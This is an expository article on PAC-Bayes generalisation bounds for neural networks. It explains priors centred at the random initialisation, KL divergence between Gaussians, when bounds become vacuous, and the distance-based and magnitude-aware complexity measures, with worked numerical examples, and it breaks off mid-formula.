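# PAC-Bayes measures based on distance from initialisation: what they say about generalisation in deep networks, and where the bounds become loose

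## Generalisation, PAC-Bayes bounds and the choice of a prior

PAC-Bayes bounds are theorems in statistical learning theory that limit, with high probability, how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", and "Bayes" refers to a loose connection with Bayesian statistics. *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (McAllester, 1999) offered early versions as an alternative to bounds based on the capacity of a whole class of models. For neural networks, one form of the bound depends mainly on how far training has moved the weights from their random starting values, which is easy to compute. Researchers have asked whether this distance explains why large networks work on new data, and whether the resulting bounds are small enough to be useful.

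### Errors, gaps and starting weights

Suppose an experimenter trains a network with weights $w$ on $m$ images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, and holds back the rest. The training error, $\hat L(w)$, is the fraction of the training images that the network misclassifies. The error on new data, $L(w)$, is the probability that it misclassifies a fresh image from the same source. Nobody can compute $L(w)$ exactly, so experimenters estimate it by the test error, the fraction of held-back images that the network misclassifies. The generalisation gap is $L(w) - \hat L(w)$. The theory assumes that training images and new images are independent draws from one distribution, so it doesn't cover a network trained on daytime photographs and used at night.

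A network's weights are usually drawn at random before training begins. In *Leveraging PAC-Bayes Theory and Gibbs Distributions for Generalization Bounds with Complexity Measures*, for example, Viallard, Emonet and colleagues (2024) drew the weights of a small convolutional network from a uniform distribution and most of its biases (constants added at each unit) uniformly from about −0.063 to 0.063. These starting values are the initialisation, $w_0$. They do not depend on the training images, and the theory below relies on that.

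### Why counting parameters explains so little

Large networks can perform well on new data despite having far more parameters than training examples, contrary to the old rule of thumb that such models will memorise the data and fail on anything new. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained a small version of the Inception image classifier, with 1,649,402 parameters, on CIFAR-10. Even without data augmentation and weight decay, two common guards against overfitting, it reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 85.75% on the test images. When they replaced the training labels with random ones, the same architecture again reached 100% on the training set but 9.78% on the test set, about what guessing gives. The gap between training and test accuracy was therefore 14 points with true labels and 90 with random ones.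 In the same experiments, a plain fully connected network with 1,735,178 parameters also fitted the true labels perfectly, but its gap was 48 points. Parameter count barely changes across these three cases, so it cannot account for the differences in the gap.

The parameter count also doesn't track flexibility in general. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, recall the family of curves $\sin(\alpha x)$, which has a single parameter but unlimited capacity in the classical sense. For any number of suitably placed points, some value of $\alpha$ fits any labelling of them. Among the about 2,000 convolutional networks that Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) compared in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, the deeper and wider ones tended to have smaller generalisation gaps. The classical theorems still hold for deep networks,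 but their bounds are too large to be informative, so an explanation has to use something about the particular weights that training found.

### From one network to a distribution over networks

Suppose someone fixes a single network before seeing any data. Its training error is then an average of $m$ independent right-or-wrong outcomes, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about such averages, gives with probability at least $1-\delta$

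$$L(w) \le \hat L(w) + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

With $m = 50{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the added term is only about 0.007. However, *User-friendly Introduction to PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Alquier, 2021) explains that this bound is useless for learning, because a trained network depends on the data. If we search through many networks and keep the one with the lowest training error, that error is low partly by chance.

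If the search runs over a finite list of $M$ candidates, a union bound fixes this. The probability that the bound fails for at least one candidate is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities, so allowing each candidate $\delta/M$ keeps the total within $\delta$ and changes $\log(1/\delta)$ to $\log(M/\delta)$. For the Inception network above, storing each weight as a 32-bit number gives $\log M \approx 36.6$ million. This adds about 19 to the bound on the error rate, which makes it vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

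The shares need not be equal, though. McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, starts from a version in which candidate $h$ gets the share $P(h)\,\delta$, for any probabilities $P$ set in advance. The cost $\log M$ then becomes $\log(1/P(h))$: small for candidates that $P$ favoured beforehand, large for the rest. The PAC-Bayes theorem extends this to continuous weights. Fix a distribution $P$ over weights. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training set, every distribution $Q$ over weights satisfies

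$$\mathbb{E}_{v\sim Q}[L(v)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{v\sim Q}[\hat L(v)] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \log(m/\delta)}{2(m-1)}}.$$

- $P$ is the prior, the distribution fixed before anyone sees the data.
- $Q$ is the posterior, the distribution chosen afterwards. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{v\sim Q}$ means an average over networks $v$ drawn at random from $Q$.
- $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(Q(v)/P(v))$ over draws from $Q$. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and grows as $Q$ puts its weight where $P$ put little.
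- $m$ is the number of training examples and $\delta$ the allowed probability that the bound fails. Logarithms are natural, so the unit of KL is the nat.

The constants differ from paper to paper. Jiang and colleagues use the form above. McAllester adds $\ln(1/\delta) + \ln m + 2$ to the KL and divides by $2m-1$. Maurer, in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, cut the logarithm to $\log(2\sqrt m/\delta)$, which *Bound to Disagree* (2026) places over $2m$. These differences hardly matter for networks. With $m = 50{,}000$, $\delta = 0.01$ and a KL of 5,000, all three forms give an added term of 0.224.

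### Why the prior comes first and the posterior need not

In the proof, let $\Delta(v)$ be the gap of network $v$ when the gap is positive, and zero otherwise. For a network fixed in advance, a large $\Delta(v)$ is exponentially unlikely by Hoeffding's inequality, and integrating this tail bound shows that the average of $e^{2(m-1)\Delta(v)^2}$ over possible training sets is at most $m$. This remains true after also averaging over networks drawn from $P$. Because $P$ does not depend on the training set, the two averages can be swapped, so the $P$-average of $e^{2(m-1)\Delta^2}$ has an expected value of at most $m$ over training sets. By Markov's inequality, this $P$-average exceeds $m/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$.

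So far $Q$ has played no part. It enters through a change-of-measure inequality, which *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) uses in its own derivation. For any suitable function $H$ of the weights,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[H] \le \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \log \mathbb{E}_P[e^{H}].$$

Setting $H = 2(m-1)\Delta^2$, dividing by $2(m-1)$ and taking a square root gives the theorem. The inequality holds for every $Q$ at once, so an experimenter may use any method to pick $Q$ after looking at the data. $P$ must be fixed beforehand, because the proof swaps the averages over $P$ and over the data, which is not valid if $P$ depends on the data.

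If $P$ could depend on the data, one could set $P = Q$ after training, which would make the KL zero and the added term about 0.012. For the Inception network trained on random labels, with noise too slight to disturb its fit, the resulting "bound" would put the error near 1%, although the actual error is 90%.

A poor prior, on the other hand, only loosens the bound. The guarantee holds whether or not $P$ reflects anything true about the problem, so the Bayesian vocabulary is misleading here. According to *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024), McAllester chose the names because the two distributions resembled a Bayesian prior and posterior. But Bayes' rule need not connect them, and *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) treats the prior as "an analytical device" that the learning algorithm may never use.

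In practice, the main skill is choosing $P$. *Meta-Learning by Adjusting Priors Based on Extended PAC-Bayes Theory* (2017) recommends a prior close to the posteriors that can reach low training error. This is sensible advice, but it is hard to follow without looking at the data. The random initialisation is a natural candidate for the centre of $P$ because training starts there and it is independent of the training images. With that choice, the KL divergence becomes a measure of distance from initialisation.

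The KL divergence, unlike a parameter count, does not depend on how the model is parameterised. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that any invertible change of variables applied to both prior and posterior leaves it unchanged. The choice of $P$ still matters. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that recent explanations of deep learning appeal to the simplicity of individual networks, such as a small norm, without a theorem linking that simplicity to generalisation. PAC-Bayes does provide a theorem about particular outcomes of training, but only relative to $P$. A prior that puts more weight on small movements from initialisation gives those movements a better guarantee, and a different prior would favour other outcomes. Whether training actually ends up where $P$ puts its weight is an empirical question.

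### Why the bound covers a noisy network

The left side of the theorem is an average over networks drawn from $Q$. It reduces to a single trained network if $Q$ puts all its probability on the exact weights $w$. The KL is then $\log(1/P(w))$ when the prior covers a countable list of candidates, but it is infinite under a continuous prior, because any exact setting of the weights has probability zero.

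$Q$ therefore has to be spread out. The common choice is a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, so a draw from it is the trained network with random noise added to every weight. The theorem then bounds the average error of these noisy copies, which may be higher or lower than the error of the trained network itself. Viallard and colleagues use "disintegrated" bounds, which hold for a single draw from $Q$ instead of the average, but that draw is still random. Bounding the error of the network without noise takes a further argument, which loosens the bound.

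### The KL divergence between two Gaussians

For a single weight, let the prior be a Gaussian with mean $\mu_P$ and standard deviation $\sigma_P$, and the posterior one with mean $\mu_Q$ and standard deviation $\sigma_Q$. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \log\frac{\sigma_P}{\sigma_Q} + \frac{\sigma_Q^2 + (\mu_Q-\mu_P)^2}{2\sigma_P^2} - \frac12.$$

When the standard deviations are equal, to $\sigma$ say, everything cancels except $(\mu_Q-\mu_P)^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Here is a weight that starts at 0.10, with the prior centred there:

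| Trained value | Prior s.d. | Posterior s.d. | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 4.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.13 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.44 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.32 |

Doubling both standard deviations reduces the same movement's contribution to the KL divergence to a quarter. In the last row, the KL divergence is positive even though the weight never moved, because the posterior is narrower than the prior. Specifying a weight more precisely than $P$ did also counts as information taken from the data.

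More noise makes the KL smaller, but it also damages the network, which raises the other term of the bound, the average training error under $Q$. A useful $Q$ has enough noise to keep the KL small, but little enough that the noisy copies still fit the training set.

### Vacuous bounds

When the noise is independent across weights, the KL divergences for the individual weights add up. If each of the 1,649,402 weights in the Inception network contributed 4.5 nats, as in the first row of the table, the total would be about 7.4 million nats. With 50,000 training examples, the added term would be 8.6. A bound on an error rate is vacuous when it is 1 or more, because even a network that is always wrong satisfies it.

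The theorem also gives the largest KL that is compatible with a given bound. Suppose the noisy copies make no training errors, with $m = 50{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.01$ as before. The bound is then below 1 only if the KL is under about 100,000 nats, which is two nats per training example, or 0.06 per weight in the Inception network. Certifying an error of at most 10% requires a KL under about 985 nats, or 0.0006 per weight. A bound of 0.95 is technically non-vacuous but has no practical value on ten balanced classes, because guessing is wrong only 90% of the time.

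In 2019, Jiang and colleagues wrote that almost all existing bounds were vacuous on the deep learning tasks of the time. There were already exceptions, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) credits PAC-Bayes with influential non-vacuous bounds for networks at the scale of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits that is much easier to classify than CIFAR-10.

### Certificate or measure

People use bounds of this kind in two ways, which the literature does not always distinguish. One is as a certificate, a guarantee about a single network that is useful only if the bound is small. The bound can also serve as a measure for comparing networks, which works if networks with higher values have larger generalisation gaps.

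A bound can rank networks correctly without being non-vacuous, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose networks A and B have no training errors and generalisation gaps of 0.10 and 0.15. Bounds of 40 for A and 50 for B are vacuous, since an error rate cannot exceed 1, but they rank the networks correctly. Bounds of 0.30 for A and 0.25 for B are valid and non-vacuous, but they rank the networks incorrectly.

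A bound used as a certificate must include every constant and account for every choice made after seeing the data. For example, the noise level $\sigma$ belongs to the prior, but experimenters usually tune it on the trained network. Jiang and colleagues searched over fewer than 20,000 preset values of $\sigma$, so they took a union bound over them, which adds $\log 20{,}000 \approx 10$ inside the square root. A measure used only to rank networks doesn't need this correction, because adding the same constant inside the square root for every network leaves their order unchanged.

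A measure depends much more on which networks are compared. Jiang and colleagues warn that a setting such as width or batch size can change both the score and the generalisation gap, so that the two move together although neither affects the other. They also point out that the proof of a vacuous bound is not evidence of a causal link. An error rate is always below 40, so proving that bound gives no reason to think that the quantities inside it keep the gap small. Testing that requires experiments on trained networks.

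## Distance from initialisation as the complexity term

The PAC-Bayes theorem becomes a statement about distance when the prior and the posterior are Gaussians of equal width. Take as prior $P = \mathcal N(w_0, \sigma^2 I)$, which has its mean at the starting weights and independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in every weight. Take as posterior $Q = \mathcal N(w, \sigma^2 I)$, with the same noise around the trained weights. Each weight then contributes $(w_i - w_{0,i})^2/(2\sigma^2)$ to the KL divergence, and the contributions add up:

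$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_{i=1}^{\omega} \frac{(w_i - w_{0,i})^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{\|w - w_0\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{D^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Here $\omega$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the distance from initialisation, the Euclidean length of $w - w_0$. Putting this into the theorem gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{v\sim Q}[L(v)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{v\sim Q}[\hat L(v)] + \sqrt{\frac{D^2/(2\sigma^2) + \log(m/\delta)}{2(m-1)}}.$$

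The complexity term depends only on the ratio $D/\sigma$, the distance between the starting and trained weights measured in noise standard deviations. The number of weights does not appear in it, so a network with ten times as many weights gets the same term if $D$ and $\sigma$ stay the same.

When a network's weights lie in a flat region of the loss, large random changes to them barely raise the training error, so $\sigma$ can be large and the complexity term is smaller for the same $D$.

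### Why neither number works alone

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) made the argument for combining the two quantities in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*. Their prior had its mean at zero, so the length of the weight vector, $\|w\|$, replaces $D$ in the bound. They split the average training error of the noisy copies into the training error of $w$ itself and the "expected sharpness", the average rise in training error that the noise causes. The bound then has a sharpness term and a norm term, and $\sigma$ sets the balance between them.

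A norm is not enough to measure complexity because it depends on the scale of the weights. In a network without biases whose units are ReLUs, which pass positive inputs on and output zero otherwise, halving every weight halves the norm. It also shrinks all the output scores by a common factor, so the highest-scoring class and the error stay the same. Training can instead increase the norm. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can still lower the cross-entropy, the usual training loss, by increasing its scores without limit. As Neyshabur and colleagues point out, the final norm then mostly reflects how long training ran. $D$ has the same defect, since $w_0$ stays fixed while $w$ grows.

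Dividing by the tolerated noise largely fixes this. Halving all the weights also halves the noise they can tolerate, so $\|w\|/\sigma$ does not change. For $D/\sigma$ the cancellation is only approximate, because the rescaling changes $w$ but not $w_0$. Both ratios still fail if we multiply one layer's weights by 10 and divide the next layer's by 10. A ReLU network still computes the same function, but noise that barely affects the large weights now overwhelms the small ones. One way to address this is to scale the noise to the size of each weight.

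Sharpness has the same weakness in the opposite direction, since enlarging the weights makes a fixed amount of noise relatively smaller. It also failed in experiments by Neyshabur and colleagues, who trained a VGG network, a standard convolutional design, on subsets of CIFAR-10 with true or random labels and measured the largest rise in error that a small change to the weights could cause. Over part of the range they tested, the networks fitted to random labels, which do no better than guessing on new data, were less sharp than those fitted to true labels.

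In a second experiment, they kept 10,000 correctly labelled images fixed and added a varying number of randomly labelled ones. Every trained network classified the 10,000 images perfectly, but test error rose as the randomly labelled set grew. Sharpness tracked this rise poorly. Norms tracked it better once divided by the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest other score, so the margin can also correct for scale, as an alternative to tolerated noise. Combining sharpness with the norm worked too, since among networks with equal expected sharpness, those with higher test error had larger norms.

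For each network, they varied the noise level $\sigma$ and plotted expected sharpness against KL divergence, because they did not trust the exact way the bound adds the two. On these plots, networks trained on random labels had a larger KL than networks trained on true labels at the same expected sharpness, for example 0.05.

*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also treats sharpness and complexity as separate measures. It takes pairs of trained networks in which one has both lower sharpness and lower complexity than the other, and counts how often that network still has the larger gap between test loss and training loss. With sharpness measured under fairly large noise and complexity measured by $\|w\|$, this happened in 3% to 6% of pairs in each of four CIFAR-10 settings. Pooling models with different architectures raised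 the rate to about 30%, and replacing $\|w\|$ with a norm of the network's outputs then lowered it to 2.1%. Unlike the weight norm, the output norm does not depend on how a network encodes its function, so the 30% rate is more likely due to the weight norm than to the use of two factors.

The combined measure had already failed in one important case in 2017, when Neyshabur and colleagues trained networks with a single hidden layer on MNIST and varied the number of hidden units. Thirty-two units were enough to fit the training data, yet wider networks had lower test error. The measure fell as the layer grew to 128 units but did not explain the improvement beyond that. Their prior was centred at zero, and a wide network is already far from zero before training begins.

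### The starting weights do not depend on the data

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, built on a method by Langford and Caruana that used a prior with mean zero. They moved the mean to the initial weights $w_0$ and called this a "subtle but important innovation".

Centring the prior at $w_0$ is valid only if $w_0$ carries no information about the training set. The theorem requires a fixed prior, but *PAC-Bayes with Backprop* (2019) argues that a random $w_0$ is acceptable because its randomness comes from outside the training process, so the prior still does not depend on the data. More formally, the bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for each possible $w_0$, so it also holds with at least that probability when $w_0$ is drawn at random.

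The initialisation $w_0$ can be the centre of the prior because it is independent of the data. The same is true of zero and any other point fixed in advance, so independence alone does not show that $w_0$ is a good centre.

Experimenters can also lose this independence without noticing. If someone fine-tunes a network on images that were also in its pretraining data, the starting weights already contain information about the training set, and the bound is no longer guaranteed to hold. Trying several random seeds does much less harm, because a union bound over ten of them adds $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ nats.

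### Trained weights lie closer to the start than to zero

A prior at $w_0$ gives the smaller KL whenever $D < \|w\|$. Expanding the square shows what this requires:

$$D^2 = \|w\|^2 + \|w_0\|^2 - 2\,w\cdot w_0,$$

so $D$ is smaller than $\|w\|$ exactly when $w\cdot w_0 > \tfrac12\|w_0\|^2$. In other words, the trained weights must keep more than half of the initial vector, measured along its own direction.

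Weights trained by gradient descent often stay close to their initial values. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) says that a line of bounds was motivated by the observation that the distance moved, $D$, is far smaller than the norm of the weights. Long and Sedghi (2019), in *Generalization bounds for deep convolutional neural networks*, write that there is theoretical reason to expect $D$ to fall as the number of parameters rises.

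Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Generalization in Deep Networks*, tested the effect of width on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using networks with four hidden layers of $H$ units each. $D$ mostly stayed constant or fell as $H$ grew, with at most a slight rise at very large widths. In contrast, a weight matrix between two hidden layers starts training at a distance from zero that grows as $\sqrt H$, because the initialisation they used gives its $H^2$ entries a variance of about $1/H$. This plausibly explains why a measure based on distance from zero would stop working for wide networks.

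Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step, is the main threat to this premise. With plain gradient descent, a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay coefficient of 0.0005, it multiplies each weight by 0.99995 per step. Decay alone would halve what remains of $w_0$ in about 14,000 steps. Both values appear in the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, who also used momentum, which speeds up the decay. If training erases $w_0$ completely, $w \cdot w_0$ is near zero and $D^2 \approx \|w\|^2 + \|w_0\|^2$, which makes $w_0$ a worse centre than zero. $D$ also grows with the number of training examples and with the share of wrong labels.

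A width-independent $D$ does not guarantee a width-independent bound. Nagarajan and Kolter calculate that replacing distance from zero with distance from $w_0$ tightens existing PAC-Bayes bounds by a factor of $\sqrt H$, but some dependence on width remains. Width can enter through the noise. A unit with $H$ inputs adds up $H$ independent noise terms, and their sum grows roughly as $\sigma\sqrt H$, so a wider network may need a smaller $\sigma$. For networks whose units are all linear, they use a different method to prove a complexity bound that depends on the distance but not on width beyond logarithmic factors. They leave the ReLU case open.

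### A prior at the start does not charge for random numbers

The KL divergence is supposed to measure information the weights have gained from the data. With a prior at zero, it also counts the random initial weights, which contain none. Dziugaite and Roy used a network with one hidden layer of 600 units and about 471,000 weights. The initial weights were drawn with a standard deviation of 0.04 and truncated at two standard deviations, which gives a weight vector of length about 24. With $\sigma = 0.02$ and a prior at zero, the KL would exceed 700,000 nats before the first training step. With 50,000 examples, the bound becomes vacuous once the KL reaches about 100,000 nats. A prior at $w_0$ gives the untrained network a KL of zero, which is correct because no data has been used yet.

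Nagarajan and Kolter formalised an objection to norms that ignore initialisation. They proved that an untrained network's generalisation gap shrinks as $1/\sqrt m$ with the number of training examples $m$, whatever the network's width $H$, because its weights are independent of the data. But the product of the squared norms of its $d$ layers grows at least as fast as $H^{d-2}$, up to logarithmic factors. In a wide network this product can therefore be enormous when the generalisation gap is almost zero, so it does not measure what determines the gap.

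Part of the unnecessary KL comes from symmetry. Swapping two hidden units and their connections leaves the network's function unchanged, so 600 hidden units have $600!$ equivalent orders. A prior centred at zero gives all these orders the same density, and the KL is larger because the trained network has one particular order. Dziugaite and Roy show that accounting for a finite set of such symmetries can reduce the KL by at most the logarithm of their number, here about 3,240 nats. That is more than three times the entire KL allowed for a 10% certificate with 50,000 examples. Random initialisation picks one order, so a prior centred at $w_0$ can give a smaller KL if training keeps that order. Dziugaite and Roy report much better bounds with this prior than with one centred at zero.

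However, centring the prior at $w_0$ removes only some of the excess in the complexity term. $D$ still counts every change in the weights, including changes that cancel out and leave the function unchanged. Dziugaite and Roy note that the theorem would also hold with the KL between the two distributions over *functions*, which is never larger than the KL over weights. But they found no practical way to compute it, because too many weight settings produce the same function. So $D^2/(2\sigma^2)$ may greatly overstate how much a network has learned from the data, even if all three premises hold.

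### The init-referenced and origin-referenced measures

To compare trained networks, Jiang and colleagues turned the bound into two numbers:

$$\mu_{\text{init}} = \frac{\|w-w_0\|_2^2}{4\sigma^2} + \log\frac{m}{\delta} + 10, \qquad \mu_{\text{orig}} = \frac{\|w\|_2^2}{4\sigma^2} + \log\frac{m}{\delta} + 10.$$

The init-referenced measure, $\mu_{\text{init}}$, uses distance from the starting weights, and the origin-referenced measure, $\mu_{\text{orig}}$, uses distance from zero. In both, $\sigma$ is the tolerated noise, the largest value at which the noisy copies still average at most 10% training error; finding it takes a numerical search. (The published appendix prints $\log(m/\sigma)$ in the first formula, an evident slip for $\log(m/\delta)$.) The corresponding guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the noisy copies have an average error on new data of at most

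$$0.1 + \sqrt{\frac{\mu}{m-1}}.$$

The 4 in the denominator is the 2 from the KL times the 2 in $2(m-1)$. Strictly, the logarithm and the 10 should be halved as well, but leaving them whole keeps the bound valid and makes it slightly looser.

The 10 comes from a union bound that allows $\sigma$ to be tuned over fewer than 20,000 preset values, and is rounded up from $\log 20{,}000 \approx 9.9$. This term grows slowly with the number of values, so a grid of a million would add only 13.8.

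Dziugaite and Roy used an infinite grid instead. They restricted the prior variance to the values $0.1\,e^{-j/100}$ for $j = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ and gave the $j$-th value a share of $\delta$ proportional to $1/j^2$. For a standard deviation of 0.02, $j$ is about 552 and the penalty for tuning $\sigma$ after training is about 13 nats. Either way, the penalty is very small compared with the hundreds or thousands of nats that $D^2/(2\sigma^2)$ usually contributes.

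For a fixed $m$ and $\delta$, $\mu_{\text{init}}$ ranks networks in the same order as $D/\sigma$, and $\mu_{\text{orig}}$ ranks them in the same order as $\|w\|/\sigma$. Jiang and colleagues found that $\mu_{\text{orig}}$ ranked their networks better than $\mu_{\text{init}}$, although the case for $w_0$ suggests the opposite. This is compatible with the much tighter bounds that Dziugaite and Roy got from a prior at $w_0$, because a smaller bound need not give a better ranking. The three premises therefore support centring the prior at $w_0$ to certify a network's generalisation far more than to compare networks.

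The origin-referenced formula is still used, and *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) gives it in the same form. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) describe it as one of the measures researchers consider most reliable. They found that it was less sensitive than many others to small changes in training settings, but that it completely failed to reflect differences in data complexity.

### A worked example

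With $m = 50{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.01$, $\log(m/\delta) + 10 \approx 25.4$. For the square root to be at most 0.1, $\mu_{\text{init}}$ must be at most 500. This leaves about 475 for $D^2/(4\sigma^2)$, so $D/\sigma$ must stay below about 44.

Suppose that training has moved the weights a distance of $D = 20$ and that the network tolerates noise of $\sigma = 0.02$. The ratio $D/\sigma$ is 1,000, so $D^2/(4\sigma^2) = 250{,}000$. The square-root term in the bound is then about 2.24, which makes the bound vacuous. The first row of the table gives this case, and the other rows vary $D$ and $\sigma$.

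| $D$ | $\sigma$ | $D/\sigma$ | KL (nats) | Square-root term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02 | 1,000 | 500,000 | 2.24 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 2,000 | 2,000,000 | 4.47 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 200 | 20,000 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 200 | 20,000 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.46 | 43 | 945 | 0.10 |

The network in the second row moved a fifth as far from initialisation as the one in the first, but its bound is twice as large because it tolerates so little noise. The third and fourth rows have the same bound, although one network moved five times as far as the other.

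The first row would fall to 0.1 if the tolerated noise $\sigma$ rose from 0.02 to about 0.46, or if the distance $D$ fell from 20 to about 0.87. With $D$ and $\sigma$ unchanged, reaching 0.1 would take 25 million examples, 500 times as many.

A network must be very robust to noise to meet the threshold of 44. Independent noise in $\omega$ weights moves the weight vector by about $\sigma\sqrt\omega$, which is about $1{,}284\sigma$ for a network with 1,649,402 weights, like the small Inception model of Zhang and colleagues. At $D/\sigma = 44$, the noise therefore moves the weights about 29 times as far as training did, and the noisy copies must still classify at least 90% of the training images correctly.

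## Noise scaled to the size of each weight

The init-referenced and origin-referenced measures add noise with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight. With $\sigma = 0.02$, a weight of 0.2 hardly changes, but a weight of 0.005 changes sign in about 40% of draws. Using the same $\sigma$ for every weight can also make $D^2/(2\sigma^2)$ larger than necessary. If half the weights could tolerate a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other half only 0.01, $\sigma$ would have to be about 0.01 for all of them. The first half would then contribute about 100 times as much to $D^2/(2\sigma^2)$ as it would with $\sigma = 0.1$.

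The magnitude-aware measures of Jiang and colleagues make the noise in each weight proportional to its size, an idea they took from a 2016 study of large-batch training by Keskar and colleagues. At a relative noise of $\sigma' = 0.1$, the standard deviation of the noise is about 10% of the weight's size, so changing the weight's sign would take noise of about ten standard deviations. *QGen* (AskariHemmat, Jeddi and colleagues, 2024) states that limiting the ratio of noise to weight prevents sign changes. With Gaussian noise, this is true only when $\sigma'$ is small. At $\sigma' = 0.5$, about 2.3% of the weights change sign in each draw.

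Relative noise also helps when networks differ in overall scale. AskariHemmat and colleagues studied quantisation, which stores each weight in a few bits. For a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on ImageNet, the weight vector had a length of 415 at full precision and 78 at two bits. The same absolute noise therefore disturbs the two-bit network far more, relative to the size of its weights.

### The best width for the prior

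The posterior $Q$ now has a different variance for each weight. Weight $i$ has mean $w_i$ and variance

$$s_i^2 = \sigma'^2 w_i^2 + \epsilon^2, \qquad \epsilon = 0.001,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a floor that keeps some noise in weights at or near zero. The prior is still a Gaussian centred at $w_0$, with a single variance $\sigma_P^2$ for all weights. Write $d_i = w_i - w_{0,i}$ for the movement of weight $i$, so that $D^2 = \sum_i d_i^2$. The prior and posterior no longer have equal variances, so the KL needs the full Gaussian formula:

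$$2\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \sum_{i=1}^{\omega}\left[\frac{s_i^2 + d_i^2}{\sigma_P^2} - 1 + \log\frac{\sigma_P^2}{s_i^2}\right].$$

A wider prior shrinks the first term and enlarges the last. Setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma_P^2$ to zero gives the best compromise,

$$\sigma_P^2 = \frac1\omega\sum_{i=1}^{\omega}\left(s_i^2 + d_i^2\right).$$

At this value the first term sums to $\omega$ and cancels the $-1$s, which leaves

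$$2\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \sum_{i=1}^{\omega}\log\frac{\sigma_P^2}{s_i^2}.$$

This result holds for any choice of the $s_i$. Jiang and colleagues arrive at the following version:

$$2\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \sum_{i=1}^{\omega}\log\frac{\epsilon^2 + (\sigma'^2+1)\,D^2/\omega}{\epsilon^2 + \sigma'^2 d_i^2}.$$

### The four measures

From this KL they define two measures that have the form of a bound,

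$$\mu_{\text{mag-init}} = \frac14\sum_{i=1}^{\omega}\log\frac{\epsilon^2 + (\sigma'^2+1)\,\|w-w_0\|_2^2/\omega}{\epsilon^2+\sigma'^2 |w_i-w_{0,i}|^2} + \log\frac m\delta + 10,$$

$$\mu_{\text{mag-orig}} = \frac14\sum_{i=1}^{\omega}\log\frac{\epsilon^2 + (\sigma'^2+1)\,\|w\|_2^2/\omega}{\epsilon^2+\sigma'^2 |w_i-w_{0,i}|^2} + \log\frac m\delta + 10,$$

and two that keep only the noise level:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma'^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{\alpha'^2}.$$

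In the first three, $\sigma'$ is the relative tolerated noise, with the same 10% limit on average training error as $\sigma$. The fourth uses the worst case instead of an average. Its $\alpha'$ is the largest value for which changing each weight $w_i$ by up to $\alpha'|w_i| + \epsilon$ never raises the training error above 10%.

With probability at least $1-\delta/2$, none of $\omega$ Gaussian noise terms exceeds $\sqrt{2\log(2\omega/\delta)}$ standard deviations, which is about 6.2 for a million weights and $\delta = 0.01$. A network of that size that tolerates every change of relative size up to $\alpha'$ therefore almost always tolerates Gaussian noise with $\sigma' = \alpha'/6.2$. It may tolerate much more, since random noise seldom points in the most damaging direction.

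Neither $1/\sigma'^2$ nor $1/\alpha'^2$ contains $w_0$, $D$ or the number of weights, and neither is a bound by itself. Both still ranked Jiang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks better than $\mu_{\text{mag-init}}$ did.

### The KL formula belongs to a different noise

Jiang and colleagues define the noise by the size of each weight, $|w_i|$, but their KL formula contains only the movements. Putting $s_i^2 = \sigma'^2w_i^2+\epsilon^2$ into the general result gives

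$$2\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \sum_{i=1}^{\omega}\log\frac{\epsilon^2 + \left(D^2+\sigma'^2\|w\|_2^2\right)/\omega}{\epsilon^2+\sigma'^2 w_i^2}.$$

The paper's formula follows instead from $s_i^2 = \sigma'^2d_i^2+\epsilon^2$, which scales the noise to how far each weight moved. The theorem allows this choice because $Q$ can be any posterior. But according to the paper's description of the algorithm, the search for $\sigma'$ scales the noise to $|w_i|$. The 10% training error and the KL are then computed for different posteriors, while the theorem requires the same $Q$ for both.

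The origin-referenced version has a further problem. Its numerator is right for a prior centred at zero with noise scaled to $|w_i|$, while its denominator still contains the movement from $w_0$. A consistent version would be

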